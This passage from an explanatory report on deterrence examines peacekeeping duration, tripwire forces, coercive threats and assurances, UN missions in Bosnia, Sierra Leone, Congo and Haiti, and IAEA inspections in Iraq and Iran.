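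This supports the claim that duration matters, and it suggests that peacekeeping deters little after it ends. Safety improvements in California outlasted the inspectors' visits, but a patrol leaves nothing comparable behind unless the two sides settle their dispute while it is there. Zeng also examined night-time brightness, a common substitute for economic data in poor countries, and found little sign that peacekeepers had revived local economies. Young men who had joined armed groups to earn a living may therefore have had few other ways to do so when the peacekeepers left.

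The timing of departures makes the result harder to interpret. If the UN left only when a country was stable, the months after withdrawal should be unusually calm, so a rise in deaths would be more worrying. But a host government can also order a mission out because it plans an offensive, and deaths from that offensive would look like a result of the withdrawal.

Zeng points out that international politics and shortages of money often influence when missions end. These shortages don't depend on whether rebels are ready to stop fighting, so missions that close for lack of money are more likely to leave an unsettled war behind. The effect of smaller cuts is less clear. The studies of troop numbers combine months in which missions grew with months in which they shrank, so they don't show whether losing 1,000 soldiers does as much harm as gaining 1,000 does good. The harm could be greater if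 armed groups see a reduction as the first step towards departure, just as they may see observers as a sign of weak resolve.

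## Studies of small troop deployments and military threats

During the Cold War about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers guarded West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what such a small garrison could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." An attack would have killed Americans and left their government no graceful way to back down, so he thought Soviet leaders had to treat any move on the city as the start of a much larger war.

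If Schelling was right, a token "tripwire" force can deter as well as a large one, as long as stronger forces are sure to follow. Peterborough's support officers had similar backing from constables, but a constable risks little by answering a call, whereas a government that responds to an attack on its tripwire force goes to war.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example because voters will punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

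Suppose a government values an ally at 6 and expects losses of 10 from a war to defend it. Fighting leaves the government at −4 and staying out at 0, so it stays out. If it would lose 5 in support by staying out after its soldiers were killed, staying out leaves it at −5, so it fights. Money spent on a deployment is a sunk cost. Spending 3 lowers both of the original results by 3, to −7 and −3, so the government still prefers to stay out. But an attacker can learn from the spending, because a government that cared little about the ally would probably not have paid for it.

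A tripwire force costs little to deploy, so it relies mainly on tying hands, which means making it harder for the state to back down if the force is attacked. A large army can also tie hands, but it can sink costs too, by showing resolve through upfront spending, and it makes an attack less likely to succeed. Comparing small and large forces therefore tests several mechanisms together.

### Would the deaths bring a war?

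Critics of the tripwire doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably bring their country into a war. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt did not retaliate, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States also withdrew its troops from Lebanon after American troops were killed in Beirut in 1983, and from Somalia after American troops were killed in Mogadishu in 1993. However, none of these forces was guarding an ally against invasion, so the cases are only a loose test of Schelling's argument.

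Survey experiments can describe the right situation, but only an imaginary version of it. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a preprint, asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on their troops overseas. The attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and the answers suggested a wish for revenge more than concern about the country's reputation. In an experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz, a president who threatened an invader and then backed down met stronger disapproval if 20 Americans had already died.

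The size of the force may matter little to the public. Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), a blog post, excerpts a survey about defending a country under attack. Support for intervention was about 3 percentage points higher when the country hosted tens of thousands of American troops than when it hosted none, and a few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty added about 5 points. This suggests that a small force constrains a president as much as a large one, but a 3-point rise in support is unlikely to push a reluctant president into war.

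Deaths can also turn people against a war. *Losing on the Home Front?* used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries that had troops in Afghanistan. The interview dates were unrelated to battlefield events, so the researchers could isolate the effect of recent deaths on opinion. Deaths increased news coverage of the war and demand for withdrawal. But those countries were already fighting, and people may react differently to the first deaths in a surprise attack.

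All these studies measure public opinion, but a tripwire has to influence the attacker. Even a small chance of war with a much stronger country might deter a cautious attacker.

### Winning before help arrives

An attacker who expects intervention may still go ahead if he thinks he can seize territory and fortify it before help arrives. In a 2016 RAND war game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

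According to Soviet records, the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin declined, partly because the Americans would "interfere in case of hostilities".

By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Kim asked Stalin again in early 1950, promising to take Seoul within days, and Stalin agreed in April. "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses," he told Kim. North Korea invaded on 25 June.

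Stalin worried about American intervention in both years, but by 1950 he thought the war could be over before intervention made a difference. Instead, the United States sent troops in time to prevent a North Korean victory. A tripwire is supposed to guarantee this kind of response, but the prospect of it had not deterred Stalin because he didn't expect it to come soon enough.

However, more than troop numbers changed between Stalin's two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists took power in China that October. In January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech describing an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that seemed to leave out South Korea. The speech probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called it a "smokescreen", and Stalin continued to worry about American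 intervention.

Withdrawing nearly all the troops also signaled how much the American government cared, so Stalin may have lowered his estimate of American resolve as well as American strength. We can't separate the two using the records, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Germany's war plan in 1914 is a different test because German generals already expected Britain to fight. They needed to cross Belgium and defeat France before Russia was ready, and they assumed British troops would arrive too late to stop them. A token British force in Belgium would have given them little new information.

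A large force might have ruined Germany's timetable for marching through Belgium. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army was there. The Belgian chief of staff estimated that Liège, a fortress city on the route, needed 60,000 defenders. It had about 25,000, and it fell only two days later than the Germans had planned.

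This supports the view that local military strength matters more than a signal of resolve, but the large British force is hypothetical. Belgium's neutrality made such a deployment politically difficult. News of the deployment might also have led Germany to attack sooner, since Belgium's plans to enlarge its own army had already given Germany a reason not to wait.

### Berlin after the archives opened

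Soviet and East German records have weakened Schelling's main example, the West Berlin garrison, because there may never have been a planned attack for it to deter. The records contain no sign that Stalin planned to invade West Berlin in 1948, or that Khrushchev planned to in the 1950s or early 1960s. By 1961 the Soviet and East German governments' most urgent problem was the number of people leaving East Germany, which they dealt with by closing the border.

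The records don't prove the garrison was useless, though. If everyone in Moscow already assumed that attacking American troops meant war, nobody would have needed to discuss it.

American leaders seem to have wanted to remain free to decide whether to fight. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they recognised that deaths in the garrison could draw them into an unwanted war, and they took steps to make deaths less likely. Those steps were prudent, but they undermine the claim that the garrison left leaders no way to avoid war.

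In the doctoral dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) argues that small forces can deter a conventional invasion, even without nuclear weapons, if the defending country has enough national feeling that killing its soldiers would force it to respond. It must also be able to send a larger force to the ally's territory after the attack. Slack uses Cyprus as an example of a tripwire that failed because the defender, Britain, could not escalate.

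Slack argues that even where both conditions hold, a determined attacker will switch to methods that do not trigger the tripwire, such as the small steps Schelling called salami tactics. A tripwire can therefore prevent an invasion while the attacker gains ground in other ways, much as patrols on one street in Bogotá seem to have moved thieves to the next.

Slack and the critics agree that a tripwire is worth little without stronger forces behind it. They disagree about whether those forces have to be in place before the attack. In 1950 the United States had the capacity to escalate, since it had troops in nearby Japan and did send them to Korea, but that capacity failed to deter Stalin. Slack's second condition therefore has to cover how quickly the attacker believes reinforcements would arrive, as well as what the defender can do. The theory also needs testing on more cases, because Slack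 developed it from only three countries.

### Which forces go with fewer conflicts

*Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, a 2020 RAND report by Frederick, Watts and colleagues, compared decades of data on where the United States stationed its forces with records of military disputes between states. Heavy ground forces, such as tank units, were most clearly associated with fewer conflicts, especially when they were near the ally but not necessarily on the front line. Air and naval forces showed little or no effect.

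In general, the more mobile a force was, the weaker the evidence that it deterred. This may be because a ship can easily leave and so signals less commitment, but the effect of a force that moves around is also harder to measure. The US Army sponsored the research and has an interest in results that favour ground troops, although the finding on heavy forces held up under several statistical models. Frederick and colleagues say they cannot establish cause and effect.

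When the United States stationed light ground forces inside an ally's borders, disputes were more common, but wars were not. Frederick and colleagues suggest that such forces may provoke an adversary without being strong enough to deter it. That would resemble the association between unarmed UN observers and more killings. The finding relies heavily on Japan, so it is weak evidence against small deployments elsewhere.

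The report also examined about two dozen crises in which the United States rushed forces to the scene. Little more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two thirds of all crises. None escalated after the United States sent ground troops. However, the countries it supported were no more likely to achieve their goals, so the deployments seem to have prevented fighting without strengthening those countries' bargaining position.

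The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reached a different conclusion about standing forces. It studied more than 100 events since the end of the Cold War in which the United States used its armed forces to coerce another country without going to war. Barry Blechman, who co-edited the study, summarised the results in *Fast Deployments Deter Better Than Bases*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. Moving new forces into a region significantly increased the chance that an adversary would back down. The number of troops, ships and aircraft already there made no difference, nor did the type of force moved in.

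Blechman concludes that adversaries treat permanent bases "as part of the woodwork". But the Stimson study looked only at confrontations that had already begun, so it left out any that the bases had prevented. Suppose 100 governments consider a challenge and the bases dissuade 70 of them. A study of the other 30 would include only the most determined governments, and the bases would appear to have had no effect. RAND's data on peacetime deployments are better suited to judging bases because they include years without confrontations.

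Neither study shows that a country could close its bases and rely on surges. The United States could generally rush ground troops only to places where it already had forces, ports and supplies, so its surges depended partly on its standing presence. It may also have sent troops mainly to crises it expected to control, which would make surges look more effective than they are.

### Threats that demand a change

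*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state tried to compel another by threatening force. The demand had to be explicit and require a material change, such as withdrawing troops. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent, not far from the 35 percent that Downes reported.

| State making the threat | Cases | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
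| Outspent the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not outspend the target | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised or manoeuvred troops | 162 | 50.0% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger states were less successful, the opposite of what we would expect if a threat's success depended mainly on capability. But Sechser makes clear that these are simple comparisons. A weak state may threaten a stronger one only when it has unusually good reason to expect success, while a superpower can risk making demands that will probably fail.

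Shows of force were strongly associated with successful threats, perhaps because they made the threats more believable. The states that mobilise may also be the ones that care most about the outcome. Democratic leaders should find it easier to tie their hands by making threats in public, because voters can remove them if they back down. Yet their threats succeeded 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 42.1 percent for other governments. Sechser takes this contrast as a reason to doubt that tying hands works better than sinking costs, as states do when they mobilise troops. The evidence is indirect, however, because mobilising troops can also tie a leader's hands.

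### Why powerful states' demands fail

A target that gives in once may invite further demands. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that weak states sometimes resist strong ones to build a reputation for toughness. In the paper's model, the stronger state can overcome this resistance by asking for less or offering something in return. But it has to recognise how much the target fears for its reputation, and military strength makes that harder to judge.

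Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer the simpler explanation that the target refuses because it expects more demands even if it complies. They start from Schelling's point that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only with the assurance, "And if you stop I won't."

Suppose a demand would cost the target 10, an attack would cost it 30, and the challenger is certain to attack if it refuses. If the target sees a 20 percent chance of an attack even after it yields, yielding costs 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 16. That is less than 30, so it yields. If the chance is 80 percent, yielding costs 34 and the target refuses, even though it fully believes the threat. In general:

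yielding pays when (chance of attack after refusing − chance of attack after yielding) × cost of attack > cost of the demand

The condition for deterring cheating in a voluntary regime had the same form, except that mistaken penalties replaced attacks on a state that had given in.

A stronger state is more likely to carry out its threat and also more likely to make further demands later, because it can do both more easily. In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested this on 1,028 Americans, who imagined advising their government in a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

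Respondents who read that China was stronger rated its threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and its assurance about 0.2 points less credible. Those who read that China had kept the deal with Vietnam rated its assurance about a third of a point more credible and its threat no less credible. They were also about 13 percent less willing to resist.

Overall, greater power made respondents more willing to accept China's demand. The experiment confirms that power weakens assurances, but it does not reproduce strong states' failures to coerce. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power may backfire when a threat is already highly credible, because it then adds little to the threat but still weakens the assurance. They did not test this, and their respondents were ordinary citizens, whose judgements may differ from those of a government facing a real war.

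During the Korean War, for example, American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950. According to research that Cebul and colleagues cite, this convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable. He dismissed later American promises of restraint, and China entered the war.

*Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) calls this problem the assurance dilemma and uses negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that assurances can help. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of Pauly's later book, reports that strong states get their way only about a third of the time. Pauly attributes many of the failures to targets that expected punishment even if they complied.

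An assurance also has to hold after the government that gave it leaves office. Before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, which gave other governments a reason to doubt similar assurances.

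## Histories of peacekeeping missions with weak and strong authority

In July 1995, UN soldiers in Bosnia fired warning shots over an army that was overrunning a town the Security Council had declared a safe area. Seven weeks later, the same UN mission was shelling that army while NATO aircraft bombed it. When enforcement changes during a war, we can compare weak and strong enforcement against the same opponent. Histories also record what peacekeepers did when an attack came, which the datasets on troop numbers leave out. The weakness of histories is that other things usually change when a stronger force arrives.

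### The safe areas in Bosnia

Bosnia left Yugoslavia in 1992. Bosnian Serb forces, equipped with the Yugoslav army's heavy weapons, began driving Muslims out of the territory they wanted. A UN force called UNPROFOR was there mainly to help deliver aid. In the spring of 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo and four other towns "safe areas", but at first added only 50 unarmed observers.

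That May and June, United Nations officials gave the Council very different estimates of the troops it would need.

| Purpose or stage | Troops |
|---|---|
| Token presence, mostly observers and police | 110–2,200 |
| Protecting the safe areas | 4,500–12,500 |
| Defending them against possible aggression | 15,000 |
| "Deterrence through strength" | about 34,000 extra |
| "Light option", which the Council approved | about 7,600 extra |
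| Arrived after nearly seven months | fewer than 3,000 |

The last figure comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). In it, Kofi Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during the war, examined why the policy failed. None of the five governments that sponsored the resolution behind the policy initially offered more troops.

The mandate was weak too. It required UNPROFOR to "deter attacks" but avoided the words "protect" and "defend", and it tied the use of force to self-defence. The light option therefore relied on the threat of NATO air strikes, which both NATO and the UN had to approve. UNPROFOR's commander in Bosnia left in December 1993 complaining of a "fantastic gap" between the Council's resolutions and his means, and said he had stopped reading the resolutions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) reported that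 former Council members, officials and peacekeepers who met two decades later described a similar gap.

Serb forces kept shelling the safe areas at about the same rate, and roughly 1,000 shells a day landed in Sarajevo. But threats of air strikes had some effect when they came with a specific demand. In August 1993, after NATO prepared to strike, Serb forces pulled back from two mountains above the city. The following February, a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. NATO gave both sides ten days to move their heavy weapons 20 kilometres from the centre or put them under UN control. The two sides moved many of the weapons, and firing fell substantially for several months before conditions gradually worsened.

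Elsewhere, a token presence seemed to deter attacks for a while. In March 1994 the Secretary-General pointed out that three safe areas had escaped attack, although the UN had only three companies of soldiers in two of them and eight unarmed observers in the third, Goražde. Serb forces attacked Goražde the next month, so the earlier quiet was poor evidence that eight observers could deter an attack.

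In May 1995, after NATO air strikes, Serb forces took hundreds of UN personnel hostage, and senior officials became even more reluctant to use aircraft. Two months later, about 2,000 Serb soldiers with armour and artillery advanced on Srebrenica. The Dutch battalion there had 150 fighting men with light weapons. Its commander had been told by his superiors that his soldiers' safety came before the mandate. He asked them for air support several times, but they did not heed his requests, some of which may never have reached them. His troops never fired directly at the attackers. After taking the town, Serb forces killed between 7,000 and 8,000 men and boys.

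The lack of troops can't be the whole explanation. UNPROFOR had over 30,000 soldiers in Bosnia by mid-1995, more than ever before, but many were in scattered posts that they could not defend. Annan wrote that he and other senior officials held back air power because they feared entering the war on one side, losing control of events, disrupting aid and provoking reprisals against peacekeepers. *The Fall of Srebrenica and the Failure of U.N. Peacekeeping*, a human rights report from soon after the massacre, instead blamed "craven" decisions by field commanders. Both explanations may be right, because reluctance at any level of command could stop an air strike.

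A weak force can also keep people from defending themselves. Srebrenica's defenders had handed over some of their weapons to the UN in 1993. When they asked for them back during the attack, UNPROFOR refused because it considered itself responsible for defending the town. Annan doubted that the weapons would have changed the result, but he called the refusal particularly ill-advised.

### The bombing that ended the siege of Sarajevo

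NATO began a bombing campaign on 30 August 1995, two days after another deadly shelling of Sarajevo. Its aircraft flew more than 3,000 sorties over three weeks and struck more than 60 targets, while a new UN rapid reaction force fired artillery at Serb positions. The UN commander demanded that the Serbs stop attacking the safe areas, withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo and let people move freely.

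The campaign closely matched Schelling's conditions for compellence. NATO paused the bombing for talks, set a deadline of 4 September and resumed when the Serbs missed it. After Serb leaders accepted the terms, NATO suspended the attacks for 72 hours on 14 September and extended the suspension as the Serbs withdrew the weapons. Serb leaders could see that complying would stop the bombing.

The UN did not need a new mandate for this. Its officials had earlier argued that a wider use of force would require one, but in September they told the Council that the 1993 resolution was enough. What changed was the follow-through and the means to act.

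Other changes put pressure on the Serbs too. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were advancing in the west, and the share of Bosnia under Serb control fell from about 70 percent at the end of July to 49 percent by 22 September, which nearly matched the division in the American peace plan. On 29 August, the day before the bombing began, the Bosnian Serb leaders had also agreed to negotiate jointly with Serbia. The case that air power worked is stronger for the siege, where the Serbs moved the weapons NATO had told them to move, than for the peace accord, which also depended on territory that other armies had taken.

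The fighting stopped in October 1995, and UNPROFOR monitored the ceasefire until December without significant violations. A NATO-led force of about 60,000, larger than UNPROFOR and freer to use force, then replaced it, and the peace held. The new force may help explain why the peace lasted, but its arrival didn't end the war.

### A small British force in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's government and a rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front, signed a peace agreement in July 1999. The Security Council sent 6,000 peacekeepers that autumn and raised the limit on the force's size to 11,100 in February 2000. Their mandate allowed them to protect civilians in immediate danger. In May 2000, as the last of a Nigerian-led regional force was leaving, the rebels seized about 500 of the peacekeepers and threatened the capital, Freetown.

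Britain sent several hundred paratroopers to Sierra Leone in May 2000, at first to evacuate foreigners. They secured the airport and the capital, fought off a rebel attack and stayed to train the government's army, with warships offshore. In September, British troops attacked a militia called the West Side Boys and freed soldiers it was holding hostage. The UN raised the limit on its peacekeeping force to 17,500 troops in March 2001, and its peacekeepers moved into rebel-held areas. More than 70,000 fighters had disarmed by January 2002, when the government declared the war over.

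The British force was much smaller than the UN mission that the rebels had humiliated, but it had better equipment, a government willing to let it fight and reinforcements close by. Critics of tripwire forces accept that a small force may deter if help can arrive before the attacker gains anything, as it could here.

British troops probably saved Freetown, but they weren't the only cause of the disarmament that followed over the next 20 months. Government forces captured the rebels' leader, Foday Sankoh, in May 2000. Guinea's army inflicted heavy losses on the rebels when they raided across the border. In 2001 the UN imposed sanctions on Liberia, whose president had armed the rebels in return for diamonds.

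### Why later missions held back

Missions after Srebrenica and Sierra Leone still seldom used force to protect civilians. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services evaluated their responses to attacks in 2014. The missions reported no response during any of the ten deadliest attacks in the evaluation, and only three missions said they had ever fired a shot with lethal intent.

Contingents answered to their own governments as well as to the UN, and some governments attached conditions that effectively ruled out force. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council that a contingent had disobeyed orders. The peacekeeping department replied that such problems were exceedingly rare. Local commanders who judged that the host government was failing to protect people often had to refer the decision to their superiors, which caused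 delay.

An incident in South Sudan suggests that a limited show of force can deter an attack. In December 2011 about 8,000 armed young men destroyed the town of Likuangole while UN troops there did not use force. When the attackers approached nearby Pibor, the mission moved armoured vehicles into their path to support the South Sudanese army, and the attackers withdrew. This is one episode, and the army's presence may have mattered as much as the UN's.

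### Eastern Congo: a victory that did not last

In November 2012 the rebel group M23 captured Goma, the largest city in Congo's North Kivu province. UN troops had helped the Congolese army fight M23 north of the city. Once the army fled, UN leaders argued that their troops could act only to support it, although the troops had separate authority to protect civilians.

In March 2013 the Security Council responded to the M23 rebels in Congo by authorising a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers within a mission that already had far more troops. The resolution allowed "targeted offensive operations", where earlier ones had used the vaguer phrase "all necessary means". In July the mission publicly told the rebels to disarm or face force. The brigade then fought alongside the Congolese army, and M23 surrendered in November.

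OIOS concluded that a clear mandate matters most to how a mission behaves. But the new brigade also came from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, which had agreed to fight, while some other contributors insisted on keeping their own troops' role separate. The soldiers' willingness to fight may have mattered as much as the mandate's wording. Western governments had also suspended some of their aid to Rwanda, which UN investigators accused of backing M23.

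The rebels resumed fighting in late 2021. They took Goma again in January 2025 and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu, a few weeks later. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the UN says Rwanda's army supports them, but the Rwandan government denies it.

The UN's withdrawal explains only part of what happened. The mission left South Kivu in June 2024, before Bukavu fell. But it stayed in North Kivu, with the same authority to take the offensive, and Goma fell before Bukavu did. A force that stays for years may no longer be strong enough if the threat grows. A brigade that could help defeat a militia was a much smaller obstacle to one backed by a neighbouring army.

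Rwanda's support for M23 also limits what any force inside Congo can achieve. Defeated fighters can recover across the border, and patrols in Congo put little pressure on Rwanda. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, pressure on the rebels' foreign backer increased as the UN mission grew. If outside support explains M23's return, lasting deterrence would have required sustained pressure on Rwanda as well as a sustained presence in Congo. Both cases are consistent with that view, but they are too few to prove it.

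Negotiations since then have shown how hard it is to assure rebels that they can withdraw safely. M23 and the Congolese government signed a framework agreement in Qatar in November 2025, and the rebels later withdrew from the town of Uvira. In February 2026 the rebels accused the government of attacking communities in the areas they had left and threatened to return, according to *DRC, M23 and AFC sign ceasefire in Doha as tensions persist* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026). Whether or not the accusation was true, rebels who believe that withdrawal exposes their allies to attack have less reason to withdraw again.

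Reuters' *Ceasefire monitoring mission launches in eastern Congo* (2026) reported that the first field mission to monitor the ceasefire there began in August 2026, as each side accused the other of violations. In October, a movement led by Congo's former president Joseph Kabila replaced the M23 alliance. By November, the head of the UN mission was in Goma talking to the new movement about renewed fighting, according to allAfrica.

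### Haiti: a strong mandate without the troops

Gangs control an estimated 90 percent of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. A Kenyan-led mission that began arriving in 2024 had about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel and no power to arrest suspects, according to the Associated Press's *First foreign troop in new gang suppression force lands in Haiti* (2026). Isaac and Morland's *Kenyan police arrive in Haiti in first deployment since UN expands mandate* reported that the mission was also short of money, with $113 million in its trust fund against an initial estimate of $800 million a year. The United States said it had separately provided over $1 billion in support.

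On 30 September 2025 the Security Council voted to turn the Haiti mission into a Gang Suppression Force with up to 5,500 personnel. The force could arrest suspects and carry out intelligence-led operations against gangs. Its special representative planned for full deployment by October 2026, according to Diario Libre's *Fuerza contra pandillas afirma que ya opera en Haití para apoyar seguridad* (2026). Radio Generation's *Chadian troops arrive in Haiti to boost force fighting gangs* reported that the force had just over 1,000 people in the country shortly before then.

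For most of a year, Haiti had a much stronger mandate but a force no larger than before. The UN reported more than 5,500 deaths between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, or about 520 a month. More than 3,000 people died in the first eight or nine months of 2026, or about 350 a month. This drop is weak evidence that the new mandate reduced deaths, because the force was too small for major operations, Haiti's police were also fighting the gangs, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of death.

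On 18 October 2026, gangs ambushed the Gang Suppression Force and four Salvadoran soldiers disappeared. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, responded by sending more than 2,000 soldiers, in addition to the 2,181 personnel already in the force, according to Infobae's *El Salvador refuerza su presencia en la ofensiva contra las bandas* (2026). The four soldiers had in effect served as a tripwire, since the attack on them brought a much larger force. Their presence had not deterred the gangs, perhaps because the gangs did not expect so strong a response.

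Salvadoran troops have since helped retake a police station, the electricity company's headquarters and a football stadium, Diario Libre reported. Haitian police said they killed at least 54 suspected gang members in two days of raids in the Martissant district and lost no officers. The Rio Times' *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (2026) found no independent count of the deaths.

The number of gang members killed is as poor a measure of deterrence as the number of arrests. A better test would be whether roads stay open and killings stay low after the soldiers move on. The force says it wants to prevent the gangs from returning, but the Council initially authorised it for only 12 months. Shortly before that period ended, the United States and Panama were seeking six more months. Gang leaders may decide to wait if they expect the force to leave soon.

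### How the choice of cases can mislead

Historians write more often about missions that failed conspicuously than about places where a few observers were enough to prevent violence, so the published cases probably make token presence look worse than it is. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) credited the physical presence of peacekeepers with a "huge deterrent impact", but also said nobody could quantify it.

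Even where a stronger force clearly made a difference, its size, authority and willingness to fight usually increased together. Haiti before October 2026 is the closest to an exception, and it mainly suggests that a mandate to attack gangs achieves little without enough people to carry it out.

### The costs of using force

UN officials in Bosnia were right to fear reprisals. The hostage-taking of 1995 showed that scattered peacekeepers can be used as leverage against the UN. A force that intends to fight therefore has to move its people out of reach first, which may mean leaving the civilians they were protecting.

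Fighting also changes how others see a mission. During the 1995 bombing, UNPROFOR's commander wrote that his troops around Sarajevo had given up peacekeeping and become combatants. In Congo, aid workers worried that people would confuse them with the brigade. If an armed group stops distinguishing aid workers from soldiers, aid convoys may be unable to reach the people who need them, even where the soldiers are winning.

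Enforcement operations can themselves kill civilians. In 1995, NATO's pilots had to see their targets, so poor weather grounded them on the second day of the campaign. The rule slowed the bombing but reduced the risk to people nearby. In Martissant, Haitian police used drones loaded with explosives in a crowded city. Without an independent investigation, nobody can say how many of the dead were gang members.

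## The record of arms-control inspections and sanctions

Arms inspectors cannot arrest anyone or turn back a convoy. They deter a government by making it likely that others will learn of a violation while they can still do something about it. Other states can stop a secret weapons programme when:

time to detect it + time to respond < time the programme needs to finish

Suppose a government needs 12 months to make enough material for a bomb, inspectors would notice within one month, and other states need six months to agree on sanctions or prepare an attack. That leaves five months to spare. If the government buys better equipment and needs only two months, the same inspectors will still notice within one month, but other states will have only one month left to respond. The inspection game described earlier covers only the chance of detection, but in arms control it also matters whether detection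 comes early enough for other states to act.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. Its system of accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a set time, called the timeliness goal. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb, such as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave the timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium as one month. The goal for low-enriched uranium is a year, because a state would have to enrich it further.

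In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states. The average was a little over two per location, but inspectors go much more often to places that hold material close to weapons grade.

IAEA inspections start from each state's declarations, in which facilities list the type, quantity, form and location of all their nuclear material. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the agency compares these lists with what its inspectors measure and with other evidence, such as trade data, news reports and information from other governments. A state that falsifies one record therefore has to make it agree with all the others to avoid detection.

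This works well for catching a state that takes material from a declared site, but not for catching one that builds an undeclared plant. The IAEA has wider access in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, where it can eventually reach a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It has done so for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement to the IAEA's board. For most of the 190 states, then, the agency can vouch at most for the material they have declared.

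The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency reports to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

### Iraq before and after 1991

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraq was meanwhile secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency could in principle demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began preparing to use the declared fuel for a single bomb. Allied bombing interrupted that effort in January 1991.

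After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN commission and an IAEA team could now search wherever they chose, and the embargo on Iraq's oil would stay until it had disarmed. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September, soldiers kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after it found files on the nuclear weapons programme. The Council backed the inspectors, and Iraq let them leave with the documents. Over the following years, inspectors demolished the main nuclear weapons facilities and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

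The inspectors' access in Iraq depended on outside pressure. By 1998 France, Russia and China wanted to relax that pressure, and Iraq stopped cooperating. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December, after the inspectors had left, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. They went back in November 2002, while American troops were gathering in the region, and Iraq let them into presidential sites it had once tried to keep closed.

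After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Inspections, sanctions and the threat of force had achieved much more than Western governments believed. We can't say how much inspections contributed on their own, because Iraq had also lost a war and most of its oil income. Even these inspections were slow to uncover some things, such as the offensive biological weapons programme that Iraq admitted to only in 1995, after four years of searches.

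Iraq also had weak reasons to cooperate fully. American officials repeatedly suggested that sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein was in power, whatever the inspectors found. Iraq therefore lacked the assurance that Schelling thought a compellent threat needs, which is that compliance will end the punishment.

### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the strikes

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. If a participant in the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions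 would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto.

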